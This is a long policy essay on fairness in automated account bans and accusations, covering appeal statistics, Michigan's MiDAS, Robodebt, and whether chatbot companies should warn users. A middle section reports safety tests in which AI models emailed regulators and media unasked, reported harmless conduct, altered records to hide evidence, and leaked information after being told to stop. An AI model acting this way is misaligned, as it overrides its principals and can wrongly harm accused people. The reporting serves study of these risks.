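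Another developer, Ed Andersen, said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators. He didn't lose his whole Google account, though some people who shared the story seemed to believe he had. But each of Google's systems may have responded reasonably to the one before it and still produced a result out of all proportion to a declined purchase.

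Noah and Andersen both heard from Logan Kilpatrick of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, soon after their posts spread. Sharma notes that most people in the same position have only the appeal form.

Meta's users have had similar trouble for longer. In 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had banned for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which they denied. Meta restored several accounts after reporters asked about them. Meta wrongly banned more users in 2026, when automated systems were handling appeals.

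An automated appeal is weak protection because it may repeat the original mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly bans 1,000 people, and all of their cases are reviewed. A reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes in 10% of cases would leave 100 of them banned. A similar classifier reading the same messages might repeat 90% of the original errors and leave 900 banned, but in both cases the company could report that it had reviewed every ban.

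Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, mistakenly banned about 8,200 accounts in 2026. When one fault affects thousands of people, individual appeals are the wrong remedy, even if a careful person reads each one. If Discord's users had appealed only as often as Anthropic's do, fewer than 300 would have contacted the company, and about 7,900 would have stayed banned. A company that finds such a fault should look for everyone it affected and restore their accounts without waiting for appeals, as Google did with its automatic unban.

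A company that fixes a fault in its enforcement system should also reopen appeals it rejected before the fix. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a banned user quotes the company's support service as saying that staff can't review a final appeal decision again. The reply acknowledges that this is frustrating, especially if the appeal "was reviewed before a broader fix was in place". This is one person's account, and the ban may have been correct. But if the quotation is accurate, someone who appealed promptly could end up worse off than someone who waited for the fix.

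### Do appeal figures show how many bans are wrong?

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than most chatbot companies do. The table shows its counts for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026, and the rates calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
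| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods and reversals about 25-fold. It would be natural to conclude that the company had become careless. The figures don't establish that, because reversals depend on three things that Anthropic doesn't publish separately. If reviewers never restore a real violator, then

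*O* = *B* × *e* × *a* × *s*,

where *O* is the number of bans overturned, *B* the number of bans, *e* the share of bans that were mistaken, *a* the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed.

In early 2026, 42,000 bans were overturned (*O*) out of 11.4 million (*B*). If half of the wrongly banned people appealed and 80% of them won, there were about 105,000 mistaken bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only a tenth appealed and half of those won, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. The published numbers fit both cases equally well. The rise in reversals since late 2025 doesn't establish the error rate (*e*) either. Even if *e* was 1.2% in both periods, the reversals could be explained by a rise from about 10% to 31% in a wrongly banned person's chance of appealing and winning (*as*), for example because reviewers had become more careful.

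The total also mixes different kinds of accounts. Anthropic bans people both for misuse and for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, and one operator can create thousands of fake accounts. If 10 million of the 11.4 million were fakes whose owners never appealed, all the appeals would have come from the other 1.4 million. Of those, 28% would have appealed and 3% would have got their accounts back. The ban rate for ordinary customers would then be quite different from what the total suggests. The case for warning them would be different too, since there is no need to give a bot time to change its behavior.

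A wrongly banned person might not appeal because she hasn't read the email, moved to another chatbot the same day, or doubts that anyone will read what she writes. Anthropic currently cautions that its replies are taking longer than normal. Slow replies probably discourage even people with the best cases, since a restored account does little for someone who needed it last month. In *UK Online Safety Act*, OpenAI says it aims to finish reviewing appeals within 10 business days, although difficult cases may take longer. That target is longer than the seven-day suspension it gives some customers for suspicious cybersecurity activity.

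A random check of bans would be more informative than any count of appeals. If reviewers re-examined 2,000 bans chosen at random and found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, plus or minus roughly 0.6 percentage points. Among 11.4 million bans, that would mean 160,000 to 300,000 mistakes. At half an hour per case, the check would take 1,000 hours, or six months' work for one person. The company could run the same check for each reason it bans people, and tell a security researcher how often it gets cases like hers wrong.

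### Which systems would give the hobbyist a fair chance?

An account holder would need a specific warning and a chance to change, as well as a penalty in proportion to what she did and a person who could correct a mistake.

| System | Specific reason | Time to correct | Proportion | Access to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for online platforms | Required when a restriction begins | Only for frequent, manifestly illegal content | Required | Staff supervise complaints |
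| Seattle's ordinance | Required in advance | 14 days, with an exception for egregious misconduct | Required | Someone able to reinstate the worker certifies the reply |
| OpenAI | The notice gives a reason | For some violations, by a deadline in the notice | Steps from warning to closure, with no fixed order | Appeal form, with a 10-day target in the UK |
| Anthropic | Warns about prompts it believes break the rules | No stated period | Any step available on suspicion | Safeguards team reviews appeals, currently slowly |
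| Google's AI tools | Says it warns first | No stated period | Only the misused service is lost | Appeal path |

Seattle's system is the best of these, and it shows that a government can require a warning without banning emergency action. It would be hard to copy exactly for chatbots, because a delivery company knows its workers' names and can usually find out whether an order arrived, while a chatbot company may know only an email address and what somebody typed. Fourteen days' notice would also be far too long for some misuse. But couriers depend on the app for their livelihood, and the more a chatbot user depends on an account in the same way, the more that user needs the same protection.

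Of the companies, OpenAI does best at giving users time to correct a problem, and Google does best at keeping penalties proportionate. OpenAI's willingness to review warnings particularly helps innocent users, and Anthropic could easily do the same, since it already accepts emails from people who think a warning was mistaken. Google loses almost nothing by separating its services when the offence concerns a coding tool. Its weak point is the security system that locked Noah out, which can still close every service at once.

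Anthropic's written policy is the least predictable, though the company may be more lenient in practice. It could commit to warning customers before suspending them for dual-use work, the category most likely to catch lawful users, and keep its current discretion over fraud, fake accounts and serious danger. For the hobbyist, the warning would need to quote the request that caused concern, cite the rule on unauthorised access and give her a few days to reply that the router is hers. In the meantime, the company could stop answering requests for exploits but leave the rest of her account working, so a dishonest user would gain very little from the delay.

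## What notice is owed when an AI system accuses or reports a person?

An account holder who loses access at least knows which company acted against her and where to complain. The hobbyist would be worse off if her employer's monitoring agent accused her of hacking. She has never exchanged a message with the agent and may not know it exists, so she can't tell it that the router is hers. If her employer dismisses her because of the accusation, correcting the agent's mistake won't reverse that decision.

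A warning to stop is also of little use to someone who has done nothing wrong. She needs to know the accusation and the evidence for it, and to reach the decision-maker before they act. The best evidence of what happens to people who don't get that chance comes from two government systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, both of which used much simpler software than a language model.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

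In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When MiDAS had conflicting information about an important fact, it could stop a person's payments, establish an overpayment with fraud penalties, and send a questionnaire to resolve the conflict (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

People accused by MiDAS described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals case. By their account, the system spread wages evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked in January and lost the job in February could seem to have earned money in March while claiming benefits. MiDAS then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online agency account, with questions about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to the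 money. One answer choice was that they needed it. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency was suspicious.

Claimants had ten days to reply, but many had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer logged in. If they didn't reply, MiDAS found them guilty of fraud, and they had 30 days to appeal. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a person accused of wrongly taking $1,800 could owe $9,000 before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds. Theresa Martin, who was later cleared, told Northern Express that she "pretty much got a bill in the mail" for almost $9,000.

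Sending more notices didn't necessarily help. A law professor told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS could send five or six notices about one case, followed by a separate fraud notice for each. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Appeals that did go ahead usually succeeded, and only 8% confirmed fraud.

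The state's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings it checked were wrong (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). That figure covers cases the computer had decided (Associated Press (2017)). The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases and, by May 2017, was reversing 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to its announcement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). IEEE Spectrum later reported that 85% of the 40,195 cases decided by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 cases with some human involvement.

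Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A reviewer who looks at the same bad data can also repeat the computer's mistake. Because of a fault in importing records, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The accused person could often have supplied the missing facts.

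The agency had little financial reason to look for these mistakes. Its contingent fund, made up mostly of fines from fraud claims, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

In *Cahoo*, the appeals court let the notice claim proceed against agency officials. It assumed the claimants' account was true, as courts do at that stage, and held that people clearly had a right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for such violations. The state then settled for $20 million, almost nine years after the oldest fraud findings.

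### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported every two weeks with yearly figures from the tax office. If recipients didn't supply better records, the scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across the two-week periods.

Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. If each dollar earned above $100 reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the calculation would show an overpayment of $200 in each fortnight on benefits, or $2,600 in all, even though she owed nothing.

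In its first letters, the welfare agency asked people to confirm or correct their income online, initially within 21 days. The letters didn't explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods had no phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients often couldn't resolve the problem at an office or by phone. They had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier, and the agency sometimes refused to review a debt without them. Officials had previously done more of the checking of income themselves, including by asking employers.

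Deanna Amato learned of her debt of about $2,750 when the government took her tax refund. Letters about it had gone to an old address. After she sued, the government obtained her actual pay records and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that an average alone could not support the debt.

The same court approved a settlement for other recipients in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. Some of them had been paid incorrectly, but the government had no adequate basis for the amounts it demanded, and for many people nobody ever worked out the correct amount.

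In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and "made many people feel like criminals". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the welfare agency design its processes around the people they serve and avoid language that adds to the shame of needing help.

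A fair deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If *s* is the share of wrongly accused people who see a notice, *u* the share of those who understand it, and *f* the share of those who can find the evidence, then the share who can clear themselves is

*s* × *u* × *f*.

If the three shares were 60%, 80% and 50%, only 24% could do so. Extra time might raise *f*, but it would not help the 40% who never saw the notice. How an agency treats people who don't respond therefore matters as much as the deadline. MiDAS treated silence as grounds for a fraud finding, and Robodebt used the average when people did not respond. An agency that has to prove its case would instead keep looking for the person or the records.

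### Citron's technological due process

The law professor Danielle Citron described many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008), years before either system began. American agencies usually make rules through a procedure that lets the public comment, and apply them to individuals through another that lets the person be heard. Citron argued that automation undermines both. A programmer who mistranslates a policy into code has in effect made a new rule without telling anyone, and the software applies it to everybody. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

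Citron's main remedy for poor notice was an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. With one, Michigan could have told a claimant, "You earned $3,900 this quarter. We divided it by 13 weeks and assumed you earned $300 in each." Anyone who had worked for only part of the quarter would have seen the mistake. Citron also wanted officials who hear appeals to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding, because people tend to trust software even when they have reason to doubt it.

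An audit trail is harder to keep for a language model because it doesn't apply an explicit list of rules. A company can still record what an agent read, what instructions it had and what it sent to whom. The model's written reasoning may also help, although it doesn't always reflect what produced the decision. The evidence would be the most useful part of this record for the accused person, since she can dispute a misread document without knowing how the model works.

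### Agents that report wrongdoing

Unlike MiDAS, which the agency built to accuse people, a language model agent may accuse someone when nobody asked it to. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a simulation in which the model, acting as an assistant at a drug company, found evidence of fraud and emailed regulators and a news outlet. It did this in one long turn, before the simulated user could intervene. Its instructions included "act boldly in service of your values".

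The card also warned, in a passage Willison quoted, that the model might lock users out of systems or send bulk emails to the media and police. It would do so only in narrow circumstances, such as when a user had done something egregiously wrong and the model had been told to take initiative. Anthropic thought such reporting was perhaps right in principle but could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

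A classifier flagged 58 of 414 Claude Opus 4 test transcripts (14%) for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. The rate was 9% to 11% for three other Claude models. The actions weren't limited to reporting people, and the tests deliberately put the models in unusual situations, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would accuse someone in an ordinary office.

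In later experiments with Petri, an automated testing tool, whether a model reported wrongdoing consistently depended on how much autonomy its instructions gave it, whether the organisation's leaders were involved, and how serious the wrongdoing was. Without that autonomy, GPT-5's average score for reporting fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic also found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the sea. It suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than weighing the harm.

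This makes enforcement by AI agents hard to predict for the people it affects. Whether the hobbyist's agent reports her could depend on whether instructions she has never seen include a sentence about taking initiative. She could follow every published rule at work and still be reported because something she did resembled the start of a story about a hacker.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite kinds of error in a scenario where a fictional company founder hid from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence. In some other runs, it passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned investors after he had told it to stop. The founder was guilty, but Lynch and colleagues point out that a model can be wrong about guilt, and nobody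 can take back an email to investors.

In another of the researchers' scenarios, an AI company seemed to be misreporting a safety test. Across thirteen models, the AI sent secrets to outsiders in 9 of 260 runs, about 3%. This count excludes cases in which a model helped a person disclose the information, as Claude Opus 4.5 did after its own email was blocked. The researchers had searched for situations likely to produce failures, so the real rate could be much lower.

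### What the model specifications allow

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both tell a model that suspects wrongdoing to speak up or stop helping. The Model Spec, as it stood in summer 2026, barred models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", including by whistleblowing. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to prefer the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. It says reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could sometimes be justified, but asks Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgement isn't good enough and mistakes would do serious harm.

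*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes the opposing case, in favor of AI whistleblowing. AI agents inside a company can read files and messages that would reveal misconduct, and developers could probably train them to investigate further and match their reports to the strength of the evidence. Human employees can also blow the whistle, but they may not see the same evidence. The argument is strongest for serious wrongdoing by a company's leaders, because reporting it internally would mean telling the people responsible.

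Better training would reduce false reports, but it would not give an accused person the chance to answer one. The specifications don't give her much protection either, because they mainly restrain a model from acting against the people it works for. If an employer tells an agent to report suspicious conduct by staff, the agent has permission to do so, and an employee who never uses the agent depends on the employer's procedures for protection.

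### When a chatbot company tells the police

When OpenAI's automated systems flag a possible threat of violence, human reviewers assess it. They refer the most worrying cases for further investigation, which uses structured criteria to judge whether the risk to others is imminent and credible enough to report to the police. In its April 2026 account of the procedure, OpenAI said it applies this test flexibly because a user may never mention the target, method or time of an attack. In 2025 the company directed suicidal users to professional help instead of calling the police, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

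A mass shooting in Canada put this procedure under intense scrutiny. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account after detecting conversations about gun violence, but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at her former school. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. Victims and their families sued that month, and the province sued in September.

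Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. It says the conversations justified a suspension but fell short of its higher standard for a referral to the police. Nobody has established how specific the conversations were, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. But the user would have learned from the suspension that OpenAI objected to something she had done, while the police knew nothing about it.

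OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish safety reports from early 2027. For a wrongly reported person, the important numbers would be how many referrals led the police to a real threat and how many ended with a visit to someone harmless. If one in 20 of 200 referrals concerned a person who would have attacked someone, the police would prevent ten attacks and investigate 190 other people. Many would think that worthwhile, but the 190 would still be owed careful treatment.

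OpenAI has good reason not to warn someone before reporting an imminent threat to the police, but it could tell them afterwards. US federal wiretap law takes this approach. Investigators can listen in secret, but the target should normally receive notice within 90 days after the court order ends. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban but doesn't promise to tell them if it has reported them to the police, and reversing the ban wouldn't remove the report from police files.

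In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor in February 2021. Google's software flagged the image as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. He learned of the police investigation ten months later, from a letter saying that officers had searched his account. The police had concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

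Reports of apparent child abuse material are far more common than referrals for violence. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. American law requires online services to make them, so OpenAI has much less choice about them. It can still include the context, and send a correction if it later finds a report was wrong.

Jeong Ho-seon (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, argues that courts should look at what a company does after it detects a threat. Under Korean law, a company could face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy complaint if it reports. Jeong therefore recommends settling in advance who decides whether to report and how to judge whether a threat is specific, aimed at someone and imminent. The company should then keep a tamper-proof record of its reasons. Such a record would help both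 a victim's family and a wrongly reported user, much as Citron's audit trails would.

### What customers must tell people

Businesses that build tools on Claude decide most of what happens to people outside the conversation. In areas such as employment and public benefits, Anthropic requires a person with training or experience in the field to review Claude's recommendations before anyone acts on them. The reviewer must have the power to change the result and remains responsible for it. The business must also clearly tell the person affected that AI helped produce the decision, though it need not name Claude or Anthropic.

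These rules would have prevented some of what happened in Michigan, where software issued fraud findings by itself, but they have gaps. A person learns only that AI was used, not the reasons for the decision. The duty to tell her applies only to decisions, so if an AI agent accuses an employee and a reviewer clears her, she might never find out. The rules also don't cover internal analysis that stops short of a recommendation, so a business might avoid them by describing an accusation as a summary for investigators.

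The review requirement also has an exception for applying a fixed formula, such as dividing a yearly income by 26, when the model uses no judgement about the individual. A customer could therefore run a calculation like Robodebt's through Claude without the required review, unless another rule or law prevented it. A bad formula can harm more people than a bad individual judgement because it makes the same mistake every time.

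The policy is stricter about criminal justice. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. A company could use an agent to check its own expense claims, but an agent that recommended that police investigate an employee would come close to what the rule forbids.

### Three designs for suspected expense fraud

Suppose a company's AI agent notices that a salesman has expensed a Denver hotel for a night when his calendar shows him in Chicago. He may have invented the trip, but he may just as easily have paid for a colleague's room or changed his plans without updating the calendar. The agent could ask him first, send the case to a human reviewer, or report him directly to the people who discipline staff or to the police.

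The Supreme Court dealt with a similar uncertainty in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). A school board had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, for dishonestly failing to mention a felony conviction on his job application. Loudermill said he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence. The Court held that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must hear the charge and the evidence, and have a chance to reply, before they lose their jobs. The ruling doesn't bind private employers, but the reason for it applies to them too, since a record can show that a statement was false but often can't show whether the person knew it.

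To compare the designs, suppose the agent flags 100 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. A reviewer working only from the file clears 75% of the innocent employees and upholds 90% of the correct accusations. If the agent asks the employees first, 60 of the 80 innocent ones settle the matter with a receipt or an explanation, but four of the 20 dishonest ones also persuade it to drop the matter. The reviewer then decides the remaining cases at the same rates as before.

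| Design | When the employee can answer | Innocent people still accused | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the employee, then send unresolved cases to a reviewer | Before anyone accuses him | 5 | About 14 |
| Send every case to a reviewer | When the reviewer contacts him, if at all | 20 | 18 |
| Report directly | After the accusation | 80 | 20 |

With these invented figures, asking first spares 15 innocent people an accusation and misses about four more frauds than review alone. If each fraud were worth $300, the company would lose about $1,200, which is probably less than the cost of 15 unnecessary disciplinary cases. The company would be right to accept a larger loss, because a false accusation also harms the employee.

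Asking the employee about an ordinary expense is fairly safe because the company already holds the claim and the receipt, and the agent can save copies before it writes. The message might read, "You claimed $214 for a hotel in Denver on 3 March, but your calendar shows you in Chicago. Please send the booking or explain the difference by 17 March. An AI system noticed this, and someone in finance will read your reply." This wording asks for the missing fact without alleging fraud. If the employee doesn't answer, someone should phone him before treating his silence as suspicious, because he may be on leave.

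The agent should report to the reviewer before notifying the suspect when the suspect could destroy evidence, pressure a witness or move a large sum of money. This applies more to an accountant who controls the payment records than to a salesman with one odd hotel bill. Once the records are safe, the reviewer should still put the allegation to the accountant before deciding on a penalty. For the review to be more than a formality, the reviewer has to examine the original documents and any reply as well as the agent's conclusion.

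Direct reporting has little benefit for expenses, because a few days' delay rarely does much harm and a human can make any report that proves necessary. It is most useful when the reviewer is the suspect. The company can plan for that by naming a second contact, such as the head of its audit committee, so that the agent doesn't have to choose a recipient.

When the company clears the salesman, it should tell him and remove the flag from the records the agent consults. Otherwise the agent could mistake a second misunderstanding about a hotel for a pattern of fraud.

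## When is it right to act without warning?

The arguments for acting without warning hold in some cases, but none of them supports doing so in general. An accountant who has been moving company money could delete the records after a polite question from an AI agent, and some chatbot users would react to a warning in the same way. Companies can also argue that warnings help people evade the rules, that uncertainty keeps people honest, and that spammers ignore warnings.

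### Does a warning help violators evade the rule?

If a company warns an attacker that his request broke its hacking rule, he learns that the filter catches that wording and may try another. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its restriction on Claude Fable 5. This argument tends to conflate hiding a rule with hiding how the company enforces it.

The legal scholar Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials what to do about people who misbehave. The distinction goes back to Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an order to a judge to hang convicted thieves are separate laws for different audiences.

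Dan-Cohen imagines a society in which the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, and each group hears only the rules meant for it. Suppose a gang threatens to kill a man unless he drives its getaway car. If the public knows that judges excuse people who act under threats, some people may give in too easily. If judges refuse to excuse him, they punish him for something they might have done themselves. In Dan-Cohen's imagined society, the public hears only that helping robbers is a crime, and the judges hear that they should let this man go.

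In real societies, the public learns some but not all of the rules that officials follow, and Dan-Cohen thinks the law takes advantage of this. A chatbot company could do the same by announcing that it may suspend people for any breach, while telling its reviewers to overlook a first honest mistake. Few users would object, because people rarely complain about escaping a punishment they expected. That defence covers only secret instructions that make enforcement more lenient. The hobbyist relied on a published rule that let her test her own router, so a secret instruction to suspend everyone who asks for an exploit would go against what the company had led her to expect. Dan-Cohen is careful not to endorse even secret leniency.

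A filter's rules are hard to keep secret in any case. Dan-Cohen wonders in a footnote whether people could guess the officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions. Few people see enough court cases to do this, but a chatbot user can send a hundred requests in an afternoon and note which ones the filter blocks. As with Anthropic's hidden restriction, keeping the rule secret would mainly hide it from honest users.

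A notice can also name the rule without revealing how the company detects violations, as a speed-limit sign doesn't tell drivers where the unmarked police cars are. The company could write to the hobbyist, "On Tuesday you asked for a program that gets past a router's login page. We don't allow this without the owner's permission." She could respond to that without knowing the classifier's score or the threshold she had crossed.

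Giving users the evidence against them works less well when that evidence would reveal the detection method. If a company suspects a user because her payment card also appears on 40 banned accounts, it can't give her much to dispute without revealing that it compares cards. It could instead ask her to verify her identity.

The burglar would still learn from a warning that the filter had caught Tuesday's message, but he would learn the same from a statement of reasons when the company suspended him. A warning mostly gives him this information a few days earlier, so whether to warn him depends on how much harm he could do in those days.

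### Does uncertainty deter people?

Harel and Segal (1999), in *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics*, argue that criminals would rather know their chance of conviction and be uncertain about the length of their sentence. If so, the state would deter them better with predictable sentences and unpredictable detection.

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested the effect of uncertainty with real money. They gave 44 students in Jerusalem 40 shekels each, then worth about $8. In each of 27 rounds, students could keep that sum or take another 30 shekels and risk a fine. In some rounds they knew the exact terms, such as a 10% chance of a 60-shekel fine. In the most uncertain version of that gamble, they knew only that the chance was either 5% or 15% and the fine either 50 or 70 shekels. Taking the money always paid more on average, by 30 − (0.1 × 60)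 = 24 shekels in this example.

Students took the risk in 75 of 132 choices when they knew both the chance and the fine, but in only 31 of 132 when both were uncertain. They took it 52 times when only the chance was uncertain and 49 times when only the fine was. The last result went against Harel's own earlier prediction that people would prefer an uncertain penalty to a certain one.

The experiment was small, the stakes were a few dollars, and nobody had to do anything they thought was wrong. More importantly for chatbots, the students always knew which choice could lead to a fine, so the results might support irregular checks, but they don't support vague rules. Baker and colleagues discuss, for example, a short, well-publicised campaign of random stops for drunk driving, which drivers already know is illegal.

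Baker and colleagues also point out that people tolerate luck in detection much more readily than luck in punishment. In 1982, a New York judge tossed a coin to decide between 20 and 30 days in jail. The public was outraged, and the judge was censured.

Uncertainty can deter lawful conduct too. The most law-abiding people may also be the most cautious, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, so uncertainty could frighten people who already follow the rules while barely affecting bolder offenders. Experienced offenders may also know the odds better than beginners do. Suppose a vague hacking rule discourages 200 of the 1,000 violators in the earlier illustration, and one in ten of the 9,990 lawful users who do security work. The company would stop about 1,000 lawful projects to prevent 200 people from breaking the rule. That is worthwhile only if stopping a violator does at least five times as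 much good as stopping a lawful project does harm.

Economic theory also treats an unclear rule differently from unpredictable detection. In *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov model risk-neutral people. When larger departures from the law bring a higher chance of enforcement or a heavier penalty, less certainty about the law makes these people worse off. But they don't mind uncertainty about detection that comes from changes in enforcement resources. Misuse filters resemble the harmful case, because a request that looks more like hacking is more likely to trigger one.

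Scott Baker (2017) writes, in a summary under the same title, that legal uncertainty can even help a firm that can ask for a ruling first. For example, a firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial regulator, for a letter saying that the agency won't take action over a planned deal. A chatbot company could similarly let the hobbyist describe her project and ask whether she may do it, without counting the question against her.

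### What if the suspect uses the time?

A dishonest user could use a warning period to finish an attack, destroy evidence or move to another service. Banks face a similar risk, because a money launderer who heard about a report to the government could send the funds abroad within minutes. When an American bank reports a suspicious transaction, federal law therefore forbids it to tell anyone involved about the report. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years.

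This secrecy can be costly for the customer. In 2006, HSBC's private bank in London began delaying transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, because it suspected money laundering. It wouldn't explain the delays to him. Shah said the Zimbabwean authorities then became suspicious and seized his investments, and he sued the bank for more than $300 million. An English court rejected the claim in 2012, holding that the bank could delay payments it genuinely suspected and withhold its reasons.

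The American rule keeps the report secret, but the bank can still tell a customer that it is closing the account. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open, because closing it would alert him.

A company that suspends a user without warning to avoid alerting him still reveals its suspicion when he loses access, as happens with OpenAI's immediate bans. If a company is mainly worried about losing evidence, it should save the evidence and make any police report before it does anything the user can see.

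Online services can often save evidence, because they can keep their own copy of a file after a user deletes it. American services that report child abuse material must preserve the related data for a year. A warning would not destroy those records, but it might lead an abuser to wipe a phone or threaten a child.

Nobody should get a second chance to share child sexual abuse material, since each copy harms the child again. The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) has a warning rule but allows stricter measures for serious crimes such as this one. Hosting services should also tell the police promptly when they reasonably suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

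The filters still make mistakes, as they did with the San Francisco father who photographed his son for a doctor. Rather than a warning, he needed someone at Google to look at the medical explanation soon after the account closed, and to restore the account once the police had cleared him.

Weapons cases can be even more urgent. If a user seems to be developing a biological weapon, the company should stop answering related questions at once, because one more answer might contribute to many deaths. Closing the whole account is a separate decision. It adds protection if the user keeps getting around the refusals, but much less if the refusals are working. A vaccine researcher flagged by mistake would much rather lose answers on one subject than lose years of notes stored in the account.

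Governments also treat secrecy as an exception that needs a reason. CDT's *Current Approaches to User Notifications* (2022) explains that many technology companies tell users about government demands for their data before handing it over. The exceptions include legal bans on telling the user and emergencies that threaten serious injury or death.

An American judge can order a company not to notify a user if doing so would endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. Companies could use a similar list when deciding whether to warn people before penalising them. The list doesn't include embarrassment or the work of reading replies.

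### What about spammers who open new accounts?

A warning deters people who value what they could lose, but a spammer may not value any one account. If a replacement costs ten cents, even guaranteed suspension deters only spam worth less than ten cents. The delay could also do a lot of damage, since a network of 10,000 accounts that each send 500 messages a day could send 15 million during a three-day warning period.

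The EU accepts this argument and goes further. Companies don't have to provide a statement of reasons, even afterwards, for "deceptive high-volume commercial content" that someone spreads by deliberately manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Volume alone isn't enough, so an honest shop that posts too many advertisements should still get an explanation.

A company has to decide which accounts are fake before it knows for certain. Google told Noah, the developer it locked out by mistake, that a bot might have created his account. The Council of the EU text preserves the right to go to court, but a person who never received reasons would struggle to know what to argue.

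A company can suspend suspected spam accounts immediately and still send each one a short notice with a link to appeal, so that a real person can respond. Software can send these notices at almost no cost. Some spammers might flood the appeals system, but the Act requires platforms to suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones, after warning them.

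### Weighing the two mistakes

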